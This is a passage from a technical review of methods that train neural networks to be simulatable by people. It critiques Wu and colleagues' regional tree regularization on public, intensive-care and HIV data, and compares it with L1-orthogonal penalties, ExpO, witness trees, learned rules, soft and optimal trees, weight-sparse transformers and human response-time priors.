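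On an artificial classification task in the same paper, regional regularization with sparsemax reached an accuracy of 0.931 with a path length of 8.2. A network with the single-tree penalty reached 0.845 with a path length of 6.3, and an unpenalized network reached 0.830 with 17.9. Regional regularization therefore improved accuracy by almost nine percentage points over the single-tree penalty, with about two more tests. The unpenalized network was both the least accurate and the most complex, so simplicity must help on this task. That makes the task an easier test of the penalties than data where a network benefits from its flexibility.

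### Four public datasets with automatic regions

Wu and colleagues next tested the method on four datasets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine:

- **Bank:** whether the target of a marketing campaign subscribed (45,211 people, 17 inputs).
- **Gamma:** whether a simulated telescope signal came from a gamma particle (19,020 samples, 11 inputs).
- **Adult:** whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (48,842 people, 14 inputs).
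- **Wine:** whether a Portuguese wine received a high quality score (4,898 wines, 11 inputs).

Here the program drew the regions with k-means, without an expert. It placed five centres among the data points and assigned each point to the nearest one. The network had six layers and no memory. For each kind of penalty, Wu and colleagues trained it at 20 strengths between 0.0001 and 10, with three random starts. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the network's yes predictions that are correct with the share of true yes cases it finds.

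Wu and colleagues report that regional regularization had the highest score on every dataset. It beat the single-tree penalty at path lengths of 3–6 on the bank data, 4–7 on gamma, 5–8 on adult and 3–4 on wine. L2 and the single-tree penalty produced few networks with short paths that still predicted well, and slightly strengthening either penalty often made the network give the same answer for every input. At the highest regularization strengths, the regional networks performed about as well as separate decision trees trained directly on each region.

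The comparison with the unpenalized network is weaker evidence. Researchers commonly limit overfitting by stopping training when the score on validation data no longer improves. Wu and colleagues did not stop early, in order to "preserve overfitting effects", so the unpenalized network performed worse than it could have. It also had only three runs, while each penalty had 60 chances to produce a good result on the test data.

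On the bank data, the plotted F1 scores lie between about 0.04 and 0.20. If one person in ten subscribes, a rule that predicts "yes" for everybody has an F1 of 0.18. A bank would gain little from any of these models, so their ranking on this data does not matter much.

Giving a single tree a label for each input's region did not help in the regional paper's experiments. With the label, the tree can test the region first and then use different questions in each one. But the penalty still depends on the overall average, so training can still save tests by neglecting one group, which fits the argument about averages.

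In the same experiments, Wu and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the number of nodes in a single mimic tree, rather than on its average path length. These networks did worse than those trained with either path-length penalty. As the node penalty grew stronger, they jumped from long paths and good scores to short paths and poor scores, with little in between. Wu and colleagues suggest that the number of nodes varies more than path length and is therefore harder for the estimator to predict. The result supports path length as something to optimize. It is weaker evidence about which measure better matches what people find simple, because the plots measure simplicity by path length, which the node penalty does not target.

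The path length of a regional tree also leaves out the work of finding the right region. Wu and colleagues compute regional path lengths for every model they compare, because a single tree's path includes tests that a reader would not need within one region. This is fair when readers already know their region, as they do in a surgical ward. With k-means regions, a person using the bank data would have to compare 17 inputs with those of five centres, which takes 85 subtractions and 85 squarings, before following a tree with four or five tests. These experiments can't show whether regions help people, although they can show whether regions help the network.

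### Intensive-care patients by severity and by ward

The medical experiments use regions that doctors suggested. In the intensive-care study, the outcomes are treatments: vasopressors, sedation, mechanical ventilation and renal replacement therapy, which does the work of the kidneys. Wu and colleagues mention five outcomes but plot these four.

The plots label the network a multilayer perceptron, which has no memory, unlike the GRU in the earlier sepsis experiments. Its input is one list of the patient's current measurements and summaries such as urine output over four hours, not a time series. The published trees for the least and most severely ill groups contain 20,579 examples between them, more than the 11,786 patients in the data, so the network must treat several moments in a patient's stay as separate examples. This removes one source of disagreement with the trees, since neither model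 can use the patient's history. Wu and colleagues say the method extends "trivially" to recurrent networks, but these experiments don't test that.

They divided the patients in two ways. The first uses SOFA, an organ-failure score that intensive-care units have long used to predict deaths, to make three groups: more than one standard deviation below the mean, within one standard deviation of it, and more than one above it. The second groups them by care unit: medical, surgical, trauma surgical, cardiac, and cardiac surgical. Each outcome needs its own tree in each group, so five outcomes take 15 trees for the severity groups and 25 for the care units. A group's path length is the sum of the path lengths of its five trees.

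In every plot of AUC against path length, the regional networks have a clearly higher AUC than all the others over some range of path lengths. Networks with the single-tree penalty mostly stayed close to the unpenalized network, so the penalty hardly simplified them. For sedation and ventilation with care-unit regions, some of these single-tree networks had both long paths and low AUCs. The journal version gives no table of the AUCs, so readers cannot check how large the gaps are or compare them with the variation between runs.

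The journal version prints four of the severity-group trees, with the number of examples at each end point. These counts show how long the paths are and how often the tree gives the network's answer:

| Group and outcome | Tests in the tree | Average path | Agreement with the network | Agreement of a tree with no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity, ventilation | 3 | 1.7 | 92.6% | 86.2% |
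| High severity, ventilation | 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 70.7% |
| Low severity, sedation | 3 | 1.6 | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| High severity, sedation | 2 | 1.7 | 100% | 51.8% |

The trees for the most severely ill patients are the best examples of simulatability in this line of work. For ventilation, the network's answer in all 11,903 cases can be predicted from whether the patient scores below about 13 on the Glasgow Coma Scale. By contrast, the tree for sedation among the least ill patients agrees with the network only slightly more often than the rule "nobody gets sedation" does, and it predicts only 363 of the network's 675 yes answers.

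The figure leaves out the middle group. If this experiment used the same 100,852 patient-hours as the earlier sepsis trees, that group has about 80% of the examples, and clinicians would use its trees most.

A reader who works through the ventilation trees can also find a suspicious pattern. Among the least ill patients, the tree first checks whether the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air is at most 0.398, and later whether it is at most 0.402. Together, these tests select patients who receive exactly 40% oxygen, a common ventilator setting. When these patients have well-oxygenated blood, the network predicts ventilation in 728 of 897 cases, compared with only 469 of 960 for similar patients who receive more oxygen. A plausible explanation is that the network has learned to recognize the setting of a ventilator that is already running.

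Ventilated patients often receive sedatives, and a patient with a tube in the windpipe cannot speak. Both lower the score on the test of consciousness. In the sepsis data, the outcomes describe the same hour as the measurements, so a low score could likewise be a consequence of ventilation instead of a reason for it. The network might then be of little use for deciding whom to ventilate, even if its AUC is high.

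An intensive-care doctor looked at nine of the trees, one for each combination of three severity groups and three outcomes. He found the groups helpful because they matched his own categories of patients, including those unlikely to need treatment. He confirmed that consciousness should matter for ventilation, and that the vasopressor trees distinguished patients who needed these drugs from those who needed, for example, fluids. He asked whether the oxygen test could come higher in the tree. He noticed that the sedation and ventilation trees were similar, and proposed new groups based on both severity and whether the patient is on a ventilator.

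The last suggestion is the most useful of these comments because it could lead to a better model. It would require retraining, since the regions are part of the penalty. His reported comments don't mention the 40% setting, and he approved of the consciousness test. As with the single sepsis trees, he seems to have checked mainly whether the right inputs appeared.

The regional tree regularization paper also reports that a clinician preferred the tree from the regularized network to a tree trained directly on the outcomes. This is relevant to the objection that a hospital could simply train a tree, but it is one person's preference and doesn't show whether people can work out the predictions faster or more accurately.

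### HIV patients by immune status

For the HIV data, medical experts suggested regions based on the number of CD4 immune cells per cubic millimetre of blood at the start of treatment: below 200, 200–300, 300–500 and above 500. The outcomes shown are death, the onset of AIDS, poor adherence to medication, and suppression of the virus. The trees use the patient's past only through inputs such as whether they have taken the drug efavirenz before.

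Wu and colleagues again report a range of path lengths where the regional networks have much higher AUCs than the rest. But the plots cover path lengths of about 10 to 22 for death, 14 to 24 for adherence and 12 to 30 for viral suppression. They set a limit of 20 for a human reader, and write only that path lengths up to 10 "may be simulable". Path lengths stay below 10 only in the plot for AIDS onset, where they run from 4 to 6 and the AUC never gets much above 0.59. By their own standard, the HIV networks are either hard to simulate or predict barely better than chance.

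The printed trees look much easier to simulate. The one for death in the group with the highest mortality has eight tests and an average path length of 3.1. Part of the difference may come from how Wu and colleagues measure path length. In their image experiments, they always fit a new tree for this purpose and let its end points hold as few as one example. If they did the same with the medical data, the plotted lengths would belong to much larger trees than the printed ones.

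The small trees for predicting death explain little about the network's yes/no answers. In the group with the highest mortality, the tree agrees with the network on 83.3% of the examples, and a tree with no tests would agree on 82.2%. The tree for the middle group has nine tests and ten end points, but the network's more common answer is the same at all ten, so a doctor using the tree would always arrive at the same prediction. Only the share of the rarer answer varies across the end points, from 5% to 33%. The pruning that Wu and colleagues added to stabilize training should have reduced this tree to a single end point. The tree for the group with the lowest mortality is better, agreeing with the network on 75.9% of the examples, compared with 55.5% for a tree with no tests.

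These trees may also contain errors. Those for the highest and middle groups have the same number of examples, 71,289, and share several smaller counts, including a leaf with 3,574 and 792. Whichever count stands for deaths, the predicted death rates don't match the order of the group labels.

Wu and colleagues report that a physician who specializes in HIV worked through the model's logic and confirmed the link between viral load and death. He also said that the trees for patients with weaker immunity contain several more drugs, which would make medical sense because these patients need more aggressive treatment. But the printed trees show the reverse, with tests for one past drug in the tree for the highest-mortality group, two in the middle group's tree, and three in the lowest-mortality group's tree. He may have seen other trees, or the labels may be wrong.

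### Fidelity, and whether to keep the network

The reported fidelities are 0.892 for bank, 0.881 for gamma, 0.910 for adult, 0.876 for wine, 0.900 for intensive care and 0.897 for HIV. Wu and colleagues take the 89% average to mean that the network is simple in most cases and uses its flexibility on the difficult ones.

The case for regions began with a hospital that wants a fidelity of 0.95, but none of the six datasets reaches it. Single trees reached between 0.81 and 0.93 in the earlier experiments with GRUs on the sepsis and HIV data. The networks are too different for a direct comparison, but the figures give no sign of a large gain in fidelity from regions. The evidence for regions is that they give a higher AUC or F1 at a given path length.

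One of the intensive-care plots, for vasopressor use, compares networks with their own mimic trees under both the single-tree and the regional penalty. The mimic trees perform worse than the networks at weak penalties but about as well at strong ones, where a hospital could use only the trees with little loss in performance. The mimic trees also have higher AUCs than trees trained directly on the outcomes at equal or shorter path lengths, especially at medium lengths.

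Both findings support treating the network as a tool for producing good trees. A directly trained tree learns from the recorded treatments, which include accidents and exceptions, while a mimic tree learns from the network's more regular answers. TREPAN's mimic trees had a similar advantage over directly trained ones in 1996. When the penalty is strong enough for a person to simulate the result, there is little reason to keep the network, since it predicts no better than the trees. With a weaker penalty, the network predicts better, but the trees describe it less accurately. The comparison covers one outcome, so this may not hold for the others.

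### Who draws the regions, and what happens at their borders

Someone has to choose the regions before training, and this choice determines which groups the penalty protects. Within each region, the penalty still uses the average path length. If a hospital divides its patients by care unit, the network can still learn to give the same answer for everyone in a small group within the medical ward, such as patients with asthma, because this shortens the ward's average path. Making those patients a separate region would help, but someone would have to suspect the problem in advance.

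Choosing enough regions can also make almost any network look simple. The staircase tree for the rule that two inputs add up to more than 1 had 31 tests and cut one input into 16 strips. If each strip is its own region, every mimic tree has one test, and the longest regional path is 1. The reader still needs four tests to find the right strip, and an auditor still has to examine all 16 thresholds. The penalty increases with complexity inside regions but not with differences between them. A fair comparison between three regions and 25 would also have to count the work of finding the region.

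Two nearly identical patients can get very different explanations if they fall on opposite sides of a border between regions. For example, HIV patients with CD4 counts of 199 and 201 get different trees, which may test different drugs and mutations. The network's output usually changes more smoothly and may be nearly the same for both patients, in which case one of the trees is probably wrong near the border. Wu and colleagues report fidelity for whole datasets, so their figures would not show whether disagreements between the trees and the network cluster along the borders.

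Borders between groups also complicate counterfactual simulation, in which a person asks what would change the network's prediction. The SOFA severity score depends partly on a patient's level of consciousness, so a doctor who asks what would happen if a patient's coma score fell from 14 to 10 may have to recompute the SOFA score, move the patient to another group and use a different tree. Groups based on care unit or baseline CD4 count don't cause this problem, because those stay the same when another measurement changes.

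The number of trees grows with both regions and outcomes. The HIV data has 15 outcomes and four regions, which makes 60 trees if each outcome has its own tree in each region. How much this matters depends on the reader and the choice of regions. A nurse on the cardiac surgical ward needs only five of the 25 care-unit trees and can learn them over time. If the regions are severity groups instead, every doctor meets all kinds of patients and needs all 15 severity-group trees. An auditor who must approve the model for the whole hospital has to read every tree in either case, and would also want to know why the same measurements lead to different predictions on different wards.

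## Other penalties, and training the tree itself

A hospital that trusts a small mimic tree to explain its network could use the tree for predictions and discard the network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin goes further and argues that people should design readable models from the start, because explaining opaque ones is likely to "perpetuate bad practices". An explanation that matched a model on every input could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong about some inputs, and the reader doesn't know which.

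*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also advises that, for high-stakes decisions, people should always aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the opaque one. According to the paper, most users of machine learning never try to do this.

### What the network adds

Wu and colleagues reply that the network can handle the cases a small tree gets wrong. For yes/no predictions, the size of this benefit follows from two numbers. Whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right, so

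$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{network}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{tree}} = (1 - F)(2q - 1)$$

where F is the fidelity and q is the share of disagreements in which the network is right. With a fidelity of 0.9, a network that wins three out of four disagreements is 5 percentage points more accurate than its tree. If it wins three out of five, the gain is 2 points. Wu and colleagues report fidelities for their clinical tasks but not q, so the benefit of keeping the network is mostly unknown.

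All of the gain, whatever its size, comes from patients for whom the tree describes the network incorrectly, and this seems to be the main weakness of the reply.

*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) describes models that avoid the problem by dividing the inputs between a rule list, which is a chain of if-then rules, and an opaque model. The reader always knows which part made the prediction. The paper reports that its own version, HybridCORELS, performs at least as well as a standalone opaque model "while being partly transparent".

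A hospital could divide its patients in a similar way with a tree-regularized network. In the ventilation tree that Wu and colleagues print for sepsis, one test of consciousness sends 67,874 of the 100,852 patient-hours to an end point where the network always gives the same answer. The network also gives a single answer at each of three other end points, and the four together contain 95% of the hours. The hospital could use the tree for those cases and mark the other 5% as predictions that only the network can make. These counts come from the data used to build the tree, so the hospital would have to check them on new patients.

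### Which trees the networks had to beat

Wu and colleagues compare their networks with a tree that a standard program fits directly to the observations, and conclude that such trees "cannot reach this high-accuracy, low-complexity sweet spot". The comparison favours the network in several ways.

In their plots, a penalized model's AUC comes from the network, while its path length comes from the mimic tree. For the directly trained tree, both numbers come from the tree itself. Someone who works through the penalized model by hand gets the mimic tree's answers, so the fair comparison would use the mimic tree's AUC.

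The network's advantage over a directly trained tree, such as an AUC of 0.96 against 0.87 on speech, may also come partly from its memory of earlier time steps, which the tree lacks. Researchers could give the tree summaries of the past, such as a patient's lowest blood pressure in the last six hours.

The standard program is also greedy. It picks the test that looks best at each point and never revises that choice. Suppose patients need a treatment when exactly one of two lab results is abnormal, and all four combinations are equally common. Testing either result alone leaves half the patients on each side in need of treatment, so neither test appears to help, and the program may split on an irrelevant input instead. A tree with three tests would predict every case correctly.

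A better search would probably matter most for short trees, because a wasted test does more harm when there are only a few. Wu and colleagues also claim the largest advantage when trees are short. However, they grow the mimic trees with the same greedy program, so a better search could shorten those too.

### A penalty computed from the weights alone

Other researchers kept the idea of a tree-like network but looked for a simpler penalty. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, use one that needs no path-length estimator:

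$$\lambda_1 \sum_l \lVert W_l \rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{orth}} \sum_l \lVert W_l^{\top} W_l - I \rVert_1$$

W_l is the table of weights that feed layer l, with one column per unit, and the bars mean the sum of absolute values. The first sum is the ordinary L1 penalty. In the second, I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second sum is zero when each unit's weights form a vector of length 1 and the vectors in each layer are at right angles to each other.

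A unit that reads a single input changes its response at some threshold of that input, which resembles a test in a decision tree. The L1 part pushes units toward reading one input each, and the orthogonal part keeps them from all reading the same one. For two units that read two inputs, the two parts work out as follows:

| Weights of the two units | L1 part | Orthogonal part |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0 |
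| (1, 0) and (0.9, 0) | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) | 2.8 | 0.04 |

The L1 part alone favours the second pair, in which both units use the same input. The orthogonal part alone hardly distinguishes the first pair from the third, whose boundaries are diagonal. Together they favour the first pair. The argument is exact only for the first layer, because units in later layers take their inputs from other units, not from the patient's measurements.

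Schaaf and colleagues tested the penalty on eight datasets with 150 to 100,000 examples. On the seven real ones, it gave a better combination of AUC and path length than either its L1 part or its orthogonal part alone. Its advantage over directly trained trees was small on the iris and breast cancer data and much larger on the diabetes, Titanic passenger and mushroom data. These comparisons also combine the network's AUC with the mimic tree's path length.

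They measured fidelity on the network with the shortest path among those whose AUC matched that of an unpenalized network, so these settings lose almost no accuracy by design. Average fidelity ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. On hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, it rose from 0.81 without a penalty to 0.92 with one. On the mushroom data, it was 0.98 with and without the penalty.

The penalty did poorly on the parabola, Wu and colleagues' artificial task, where only tree regularization combined a high AUC with a short path. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that the penalty had little variety to work with because the task has only two inputs. The geometry supports this, since the network's first layer has 100 units but at most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other.

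They could not get stronger tree regularization to shorten the path on five of the seven real datasets, so they report no results for it there. Wu and colleagues themselves called the early version unreliable, but researchers may also tune a rival method less carefully than their own.

On the parabola, training took 43 seconds with the L1-orthogonal penalty and 2,842 seconds with tree regularization. On the breast cancer data, it took 6 and 471 seconds. Wu and colleagues had claimed that tree regularization takes less than twice as long as L2. Their claim and these results can both be true, because their GRUs are slow to train even without a penalty, while the networks in this comparison are small and fast to train.

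Schaaf and colleagues found that stronger penalties made the mimic trees less stable. They trained ten networks from different random starts and measured the share of test inputs on which all ten mimic trees gave the same answer. On the Titanic data, this share fell from 100% to 70% as the average path length dropped from 4.7 to 2.4. On the diabetes data with a moderate penalty, it was 59%, so a patient's predicted outcome often depended on which network the tree mimicked. Wu and colleagues reported the opposite trend, with nearly identical trees under a strong penalty on both the artificial sequences and the sepsis data, but they compared the trees' shapes rather than their predictions.

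Schaaf and colleagues also doubt that the tree with the shortest average path is the most useful. With a strong penalty, their mushroom tree had a single test, whether the mushroom is odourless, and the network's AUC was 0.88. Anyone can simulate this tree, but they considered it too meagre to support conclusions about the network and preferred one with an average path length of 6.1.

### Simple behaviour around each input

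A network can also be simple near every input without resembling any small tree overall. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, train for this with ExpO. For each training example, ExpO draws random points nearby and fits a weighted sum of the input features to the network's outputs at those points. The penalty is the average squared gap between the network's outputs and the weighted sum. Unlike a decision tree, the best-fitting sum changes smoothly with the network's outputs, so the penalty has a gradient and needs no estimator.

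The program needs at least as many nearby points as there are inputs, because a weighted sum can exactly match a smaller number of points. The penalty therefore takes a lot of computation for data with many inputs. A faster version varies one randomly chosen input at a time.

ExpO and tree regularization measure simplicity differently. A weighted sum of 50 inputs has an ExpO penalty of zero, but a large mimic tree. A tree with a single test, which outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, is small but has an ExpO penalty above zero near the threshold. If the nearby points are spread evenly around the threshold, the best straight line through them has a typical error of 0.25. Plumb and colleagues likewise note that small decision trees are hard to explain with local weighted sums.

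They tested ExpO on seven regression tasks, where the network predicts a number, with 20 runs each. The error on new data stayed about the same or fell. On the largest task, predicting a song's release year, the mean squared error fell from 0.583 to 0.557. The fit of the local explanations improved by at least 25% on every task. On a medical task, predicting death in hospital, the penalty did not change accuracy and improved the explanations by half or more.

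Plumb and colleagues also ran an experiment with people, which is rare in work on this kind of penalty. Sixty online participants had to raise a network's predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, and they saw a new local explanation after each step. The program hid the feature names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about houses.

Participants needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO network, compared with 11.45 with an ordinarily trained one. ExpO's explanations were rated more useful by 28 participants and the ordinary network's by 11, while 15 chose neither. These results exclude six participants who took an extreme number of steps in some round, probably by clicking at random.

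This task resembles counterfactual simulation, because participants had to work out what would change the output. It does not show that they could simulate the network, because each explanation covers one house and its close neighbours, and participants needed a new explanation when they moved away from that house.

### A game between a network and its simple imitators

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, apply a similar idea to molecules and sequences. They describe training as a cooperative game. For each example, a simple model called a witness adjusts itself to imitate the network on a group of similar examples. The network then adjusts itself to predict well and stay close to its witnesses. In symbols, training minimizes

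$$\sum_i \Big[ \text{loss}(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \min_{g} \frac{1}{|B_i|} \sum_{x_j \in B_i} d\big(f(x_j), g(x_j)\big) \Big]$$

where f is the network, g is a witness from the chosen simple family, B_i is the group around example i, and d measures disagreement. The program fits each witness and then holds it fixed while it adjusts the network. A witness can therefore be a decision tree, even though a tree has no useful gradient of its own.

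A tree in which every path has at most k tests can have up to 2^k end points, so it can give each of 2^k different examples its own end point and match the network perfectly. Lee and colleagues prove that the penalty has an effect only on groups of at least 2^k + 1 examples, so they limit the depth of each tree according to the size of its group.

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained networks to predict the results of 12 toxicity tests for 7,831 molecules. The network takes as input a graph of a molecule's atoms and bonds, while the witness trees test for particular chemical substructures. The penalized network reached an AUC of 0.826, compared with 0.815 for an unpenalized one. When they replaced the penalty with a strict limit on disagreement in every group, the AUC fell to 0.744. A single directly trained tree, with its depth tuned between 2 and 30, reached 0.617.

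The toxicity result is the best evidence here for keeping a network, since a single tree's AUC is about 0.2 lower. That tree used the standard substructure lists, though, and might improve with better inputs. The witness trees had an AUC of 0.824, almost the same as the network's, but they cannot replace the network because the program builds each one from the network's predictions for similar molecules.

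About 40% of the molecules have a group of two or fewer. A tree with one test can usually match the network on two molecules, so the penalty hardly constrains the network around those molecules. For the other 60%, the median group has 59 molecules, which allows a tree with up to five tests per path. A chemist can follow such a tree, but has to read a different one for each molecule. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a network that behaves simply in each neighbourhood is not necessarily interpretable itself.

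### Learning the rules along with the network

Regional tree regularization requires someone to choose the regions before training. Nanfack, Temple and Frénay (2021), in *Global Explanations with Decision Rules*, consider this impractical and let training find the regions. Each rule defines a box, such as "age between 40 and 60 and blood pressure below 100". The box's hard edges provide no useful gradient, so they replace the edges with steep but smooth curves.

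Training alternates between two models:

1. The network trains for one pass through the data. Its loss includes a penalty for disagreeing with the rule model on artificial examples that the rule model generates.
2. The program relabels the training data with the network's predictions and adjusts the boxes to fit them.

The program also recalculates the penalty strength λ at each step so that the update improves both the predictions and the agreement with the rules. Users don't have to search for a good λ, but they can't choose a simpler model with lower accuracy.

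The method allows two to four boxes per class. With 20 inputs, each box can have up to 40 boundaries, so eight boxes could have 320. Nanfack and colleagues therefore suggest reading the boxes directly only when there are few inputs. Otherwise they train an ordinary mimic tree on the finished network for the reader to use instead.

They evaluated the method on seven public datasets, chosen because networks usually outperform decision trees on them. They report that fidelity increases and accuracy is "marginally impacted". The choice of datasets makes sense for a method that keeps the network, but it means the results can't show how often a directly trained tree would have been enough.

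### Training the tree directly

If the network is only a way to get a good tree, it would be simpler to train the tree directly. But an ordinary tree, like average path length, has no useful gradient.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replace each test with a weighted sum of all the inputs, which gives a probability of going right. The predictions then change smoothly, so gradient descent can train the whole tree. On handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45% test accuracy when trained on the true labels, and 96.76% when trained on the outputs of a neural network. The network reached 99.21%.

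A soft tree is shaped like a decision tree, but a person cannot work through it, because each image has 784 pixels and following one path through eight tests takes 6,272 multiplications. Wu and colleagues treat the method as a way to compress a network into a smaller one, and note that even a small neural model may not be interpretable. They also mention neural-backed decision trees, which replace only a network's final layer with a tree. A person could follow the tree, but would still depend on the rest of the network for its inputs.

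*GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient descent to train ordinary trees that compare one input with a threshold at each test. Each test has a score for each input and a set of thresholds. During prediction, the test uses the highest-scoring input and gives a strict yes or no. The gradient calculation treats this yes/no step as smooth, so the gradient is only approximate, but all the tests can improve together, unlike in a greedy program. The paper reports better results than existing tree methods on tasks with two classes and competitive results on tasks with more. The tree with a memory, which could follow a sequence by storing a number between steps, relies on the same kind of training.

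*Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019) takes another approach, searching for the tree that minimizes the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each end point. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra end point has to correct more than 1% of the examples to be worthwhile. The program discards a partial tree once it can prove that no tree grown from it would beat the best one found so far. When the search finishes, the resulting tree is provably optimal on the training data. Because the penalty counts end points, it limits the total size of the tree an auditor has to read, not the average path length.

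The number of possible trees makes this search slow. If each of the 35 sepsis measurements had 100 candidate thresholds, there would be 3,500 possible tests and about 43 billion ways to fill a balanced tree of only three tests. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) describe a method that searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and uses the greedy method near the end points. They report that it runs orders of magnitude faster than fully optimal methods, with a negligible loss in performance.

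These programs make Rudin's objection stronger than it was in 2017, when the greedy tree was the usual alternative. One clinician preferred a mimic tree to a directly trained one, but a conventional program produced the latter. The experiment still missing for the sepsis and HIV data would compare the mimic trees with near-optimal trees of the same size, giving both summaries of each patient's history.

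### Networks with very few connections

Training a tree directly does not help with tasks such as predicting the next word of a text, for which no small tree works well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead constrain the connections in transformers, the networks behind current language models. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, so that each unit ends up with only a few connections. This is stricter than an L1 penalty, which shrinks weights but does not fix how many remain.

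The researchers trained small transformers on computer code and gave them simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks with similar overall performance. In the quotation-mark circuit, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later part of the network copies that information to the place where the text must close.

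A person can follow this circuit to predict which mark the network will choose, which comes close to forward simulation for that task. But the circuit does not show how the network handles other code, and the whole network is far too large for hand calculation, so people can inspect it piece by piece but cannot simulate it in Lipton's sense. Gao and colleagues report that sparser weights make the network less capable, that larger networks ease this trade-off, and that keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

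### The methods compared

| Method | What training constrains | What the reader simulates | Reported accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree regularization | Average path length of a mimic tree, overall or by region | The mimic tree | None at mild strengths; 0.045 in AUC for ventilation at λ = 2,000 |
| L1-orthogonal penalty | Number of inputs each unit reads, and overlap between units | The mimic tree | About none at the chosen settings on real data; poor on the parabola |
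| ExpO | Error of a weighted sum around each example | A weighted sum, valid near one input | None, or a small gain |
| Game with witnesses | Disagreement with a simple model in each group of similar examples | A small tree for one molecule and its relatives | Gain of 0.011 in AUC with the penalty; loss of 0.071 with the strict limit |
| Rules learned with the network | Disagreement with box-shaped rules | A mimic tree, or the boxes if there are few inputs | "Marginal" |
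| Soft tree | The tree's shape, but not the size of each test | Nothing in reasonable time | 2.5 percentage points below the network on digits |
| GradTree | Each test compares one input with a threshold | The model itself | Better than other trees on two-class tasks; competitive on the rest |
| Optimal sparse tree | Number of end points | The model itself | Little on most noisy tabular data, according to Rudin |
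| Weight-sparse transformer | Number of nonzero weights | A circuit for one simple task | Capability falls as the weights become sparser |

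## Human response time as the target of the search

The other penalties and searches described so far target quantities a computer can calculate, such as path length or the number of end points. Lage and colleagues doubt that any such quantity captures interpretability in every setting, and they cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. Their method, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, instead times people as they work out the predictions of accurate models, and uses the times to decide which model to test next.

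The search looks for the model M with the highest product of fit and interpretability:

$$\max_{M}\; p(X \mid M)\; p(M)$$

The fit, p(X | M), measures how well the model M accounts for the data X. The prior, p(M), expresses how strongly someone favours a model before seeing the data. For example, an L1 penalty corresponds to a prior that favours small weights. Lage and colleagues estimate the prior from people's response times.

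### Fit and interpretability

The fit depends only on the model's accuracy:

$$p(X \mid M) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-C\,\ell(1 - \text{accuracy})}$$

Here Z is the same for every model and C sets how steeply the fit falls. The function ℓ is zero up to a chosen error rate, then curves upward, then rises in a straight line. Any model within that rate therefore counts as good, and greater accuracy does not improve its fit.

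Lage and colleagues discard every model that exceeds the allowed error rate and treat the rest as fitting the data equally well. On census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the threshold is 80% accuracy, so a tree that is right 83% of the time has no advantage over one that is right 80%. The model with the highest product is then the one that people find easiest. A conference reviewer of the paper suggested dropping the probabilities and just asking for accuracy above a threshold and a good response time.

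The human interpretability score of a model M for an input x is a time cap minus the mean time people take to work out the model's prediction:

$$\text{HIS}(x, M) = \max\big(0,\; T_{\text{cap}} - \overline{T}(x, M)\big)$$

The prior p(M) is proportional to the average of this score over the inputs. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that takes people 20 seconds scores 40, and one that takes 70 seconds scores 0.

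The cap is supposed to be high enough to affect only outliers. But if the candidates differed in fit, it would also determine how much a second of response time counts relative to accuracy. Raising the cap from 60 to 600 seconds changes the scores of the two faster trees from 40 and 30 to 580 and 570. Their ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.02, so a tiny difference in fit could reverse their order. Giving all candidates the same fit avoids this problem.

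The formula does not include whether people's answers are right. A tree that quickly leads people to the wrong answer scores as well as one that quickly leads them to the right one, and the same reviewer remarked that such a model should count as uninterpretable. The quizzes follow the design of *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which reports response times only for participants who answered correctly. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) instructed participants to put accuracy before speed, which makes a fast answer more likely to mean an easy question.

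Another simple remedy is to divide the mean time by the share of correct answers. A tree that takes 10 seconds with 60% correct answers would then count as 16.7 seconds, and one that takes 12 seconds with 95% correct would count as 12.6 seconds.

### From 500 trees to the next quiz

The search proceeds as follows:

1. Train a collection of models that exceed the accuracy threshold, either 500 decision trees or 250 neural networks.
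2. Quiz people on one model. Each question shows the tree and the values of the features it uses, and the participant gives the tree's prediction. The quiz has eight questions, and the result is the mean response time.
3. Estimate the response times of all the untested models from those of the tested ones.
4. Choose the next model to test, and return to step 2.

To get a varied collection, the program randomly chooses each tree's settings, including its maximum depth (one to seven questions) and how many features it considers for each question. It then prunes the tree. Lage and colleagues set the accuracy threshold a little below the best a tree can do, because a higher threshold would leave too few distinct models. On the mushroom data, where the task is to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, trees can reach 100% accuracy and the threshold is 95%.

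The depth limit caps each prediction at seven questions, so every candidate is already simulatable by most standards. The search can only make an easy task somewhat easier, which may help explain why differences between models were hard to detect.

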